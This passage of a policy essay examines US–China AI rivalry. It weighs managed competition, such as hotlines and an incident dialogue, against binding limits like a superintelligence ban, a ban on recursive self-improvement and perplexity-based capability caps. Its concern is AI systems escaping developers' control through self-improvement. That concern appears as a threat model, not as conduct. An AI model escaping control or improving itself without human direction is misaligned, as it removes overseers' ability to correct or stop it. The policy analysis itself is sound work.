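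The disagreement about speed depends on whether AI research will soon become self-sustaining. If it will, Mazarr's societal strengths might not have time to matter. If progress continues to depend on chips, experiments and slow adoption by millions of organizations, a country has time to test its models properly. Only the first possibility is a reason to hurry, but safety matters in both. Developers are most likely to lose control of a self-improving system, and a country would not benefit from being the first to build one that nobody can control.

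### Limits on the technology itself

Supporters of binding limits think managed competition addresses the wrong danger. Red lines and hotlines depend on governments being able to control their AI systems. If the main risk is that a system escapes control, two governments could keep every promise to each other and still suffer a disaster, because the framework leaves each free to keep building more powerful models.

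Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover AI that people already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

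The narrower ban suits the US–China problem better. If neither country let AI improve itself without human direction, a small lead would be less likely to grow into a decisive one, and the case for racing would be much weaker. Lawmakers would still have to define where ordinary programming ends and self-improvement begins. As Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

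An American ban would not bind Chinese laboratories. Its supporters can reply that Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so they would slow down too, at least for a while. A lasting slowdown would need an international agreement, such as the draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, and neither government has accepted the inspections it would require.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a less drastic proposal on November 30, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and a company could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

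Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each piece of text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to what actually came next. Then:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

If a model gave two right answers probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Better models score lower. The measure is precise and takes little compute, which is useful in an agreement. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

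Perplexity would be even harder for the United States and China to use. Models divide text into pieces of different sizes, so their scores can't be compared until everyone adopts a common unit. The two governments would also have to agree on a test text and keep it secret from developers. An English text would favor different models than a Chinese one. Above all, a company could report an older model and hide its best one.

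Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's plan, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. A slowdown designed by the leading company could easily protect its position. Beijing similarly suspects that limits designed by the United States would protect the American lead.

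### A step toward limits, or a substitute

Managed competition could lead to binding limits. A government that wants to cap AI capabilities needs agreed definitions, a record of past incidents, technical officials who know their counterparts and some way to check compliance. The official dialogue could produce all of these before either side accepts a cap. Sullivan argued similarly in 2025 that the existential risks were too hard to plan for, but that dealing with nearer problems such as cyberattacks would build the "muscles" to handle them.

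Labenz replied that this depends on how much time there is, and the Cold War shows why. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. These agreements helped prepare the way for limits on missiles, but those limits did not come until 1972, and in those nine years the Soviet stockpile of warheads more than tripled.

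Greater numbers alone did not make nuclear weapons harder to control, at least not to the degree that Amodei fears with AI. Nine years of managed competition in AI would also cover many generations of models. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) observes that most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up with AI.

Managed competition could also delay limits in more direct ways. Leaders who have announced a dialogue can tell worried voters that they are dealing with the problem. Companies can argue that the two countries have agreed to compete on capability, so a domestic limit would amount to giving up. An incident channel that works well might even prevent the kind of scare that has often led to arms control. Sullivan expects Congress to act mainly after real harm, as it did after the September 11 attacks. A period of successful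 management could therefore end with much more powerful systems and no limits, though that is not a reason to want a worse channel.

Whether managed competition is a step toward binding limits or a substitute for them therefore depends largely on whether dangerous loss of control is years or decades away. If it is decades away, Sullivan's sequence is sensible, and a ban now would give up large benefits to avoid a distant risk. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months for a very damaging swarm is even roughly right, a dialogue that takes four months to hold its first session is far too slow to come first. Governments would have to negotiate capability limits alongside the hotline, much as Washington and Moscow did with the test ban.

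### A framework that only one side has named

In Glasgow, Rudd said Xi's preferred alternative to managed competition was "no conflict, no confrontation, mutual respect and win-win cooperation". He cited Beijing's return to military and political talks as evidence that it was tacitly practising managed competition anyway, but he called these moves tactical adjustments and did not know how long they would last.

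If Beijing accepted Rudd's label, it would weaken its complaint that chip controls are coercion. Accepting "mutual respect" would likewise be a concession for Washington, because in Chinese usage the phrase includes respect for China's political system and its position on Taiwan. Xiang's complaint about Amodei also applies to Rudd's framework, which combines cooperation with efforts to hold a rival back. Many in Beijing object to that combination, though the framework's supporters consider it realistic.

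Rivals have reached agreements without a common label before. Moscow called its Cold War policy "peaceful coexistence" and Washington called its own "containment", yet they agreed on the hotline and the test ban. In 1972 they also signed a statement of Basic Principles, which endorsed peaceful coexistence and rejected attempts to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense. Each side soon accused the other of violating it in the Middle East and Africa. The specific missile limits they signed at the same summit held up much better.

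For AI, tacit practice is probably enough for anything that each government would do anyway or can easily observe, such as answering an incident line, testing its own models or not attacking hospitals. But if a limit would make one side give up a real advantage and the other side can't easily check compliance, both need to sign a text, because a government can abandon a tacit understanding without admitting it ever had one. The text would only have to cover the limit, and could leave each side to describe the wider relationship however it liked.

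This would not satisfy Pottinger and Gallagher, who believe that the Party does not want to coexist indefinitely with powerful liberal countries. If they are right, Beijing rejects the label because it rejects the lasting coexistence that the label describes. Heer thinks China's leaders are interested in peaceful coexistence, especially when the alternative is a struggle that neither side could sustainably win. China's willingness to keep talking fits both views, because a government that only wanted to gain time would also attend the meetings. Beijing would give stronger evidence for Heer's view if it kept a commitment after a change in AI capabilities had made doing so disadvantageous.
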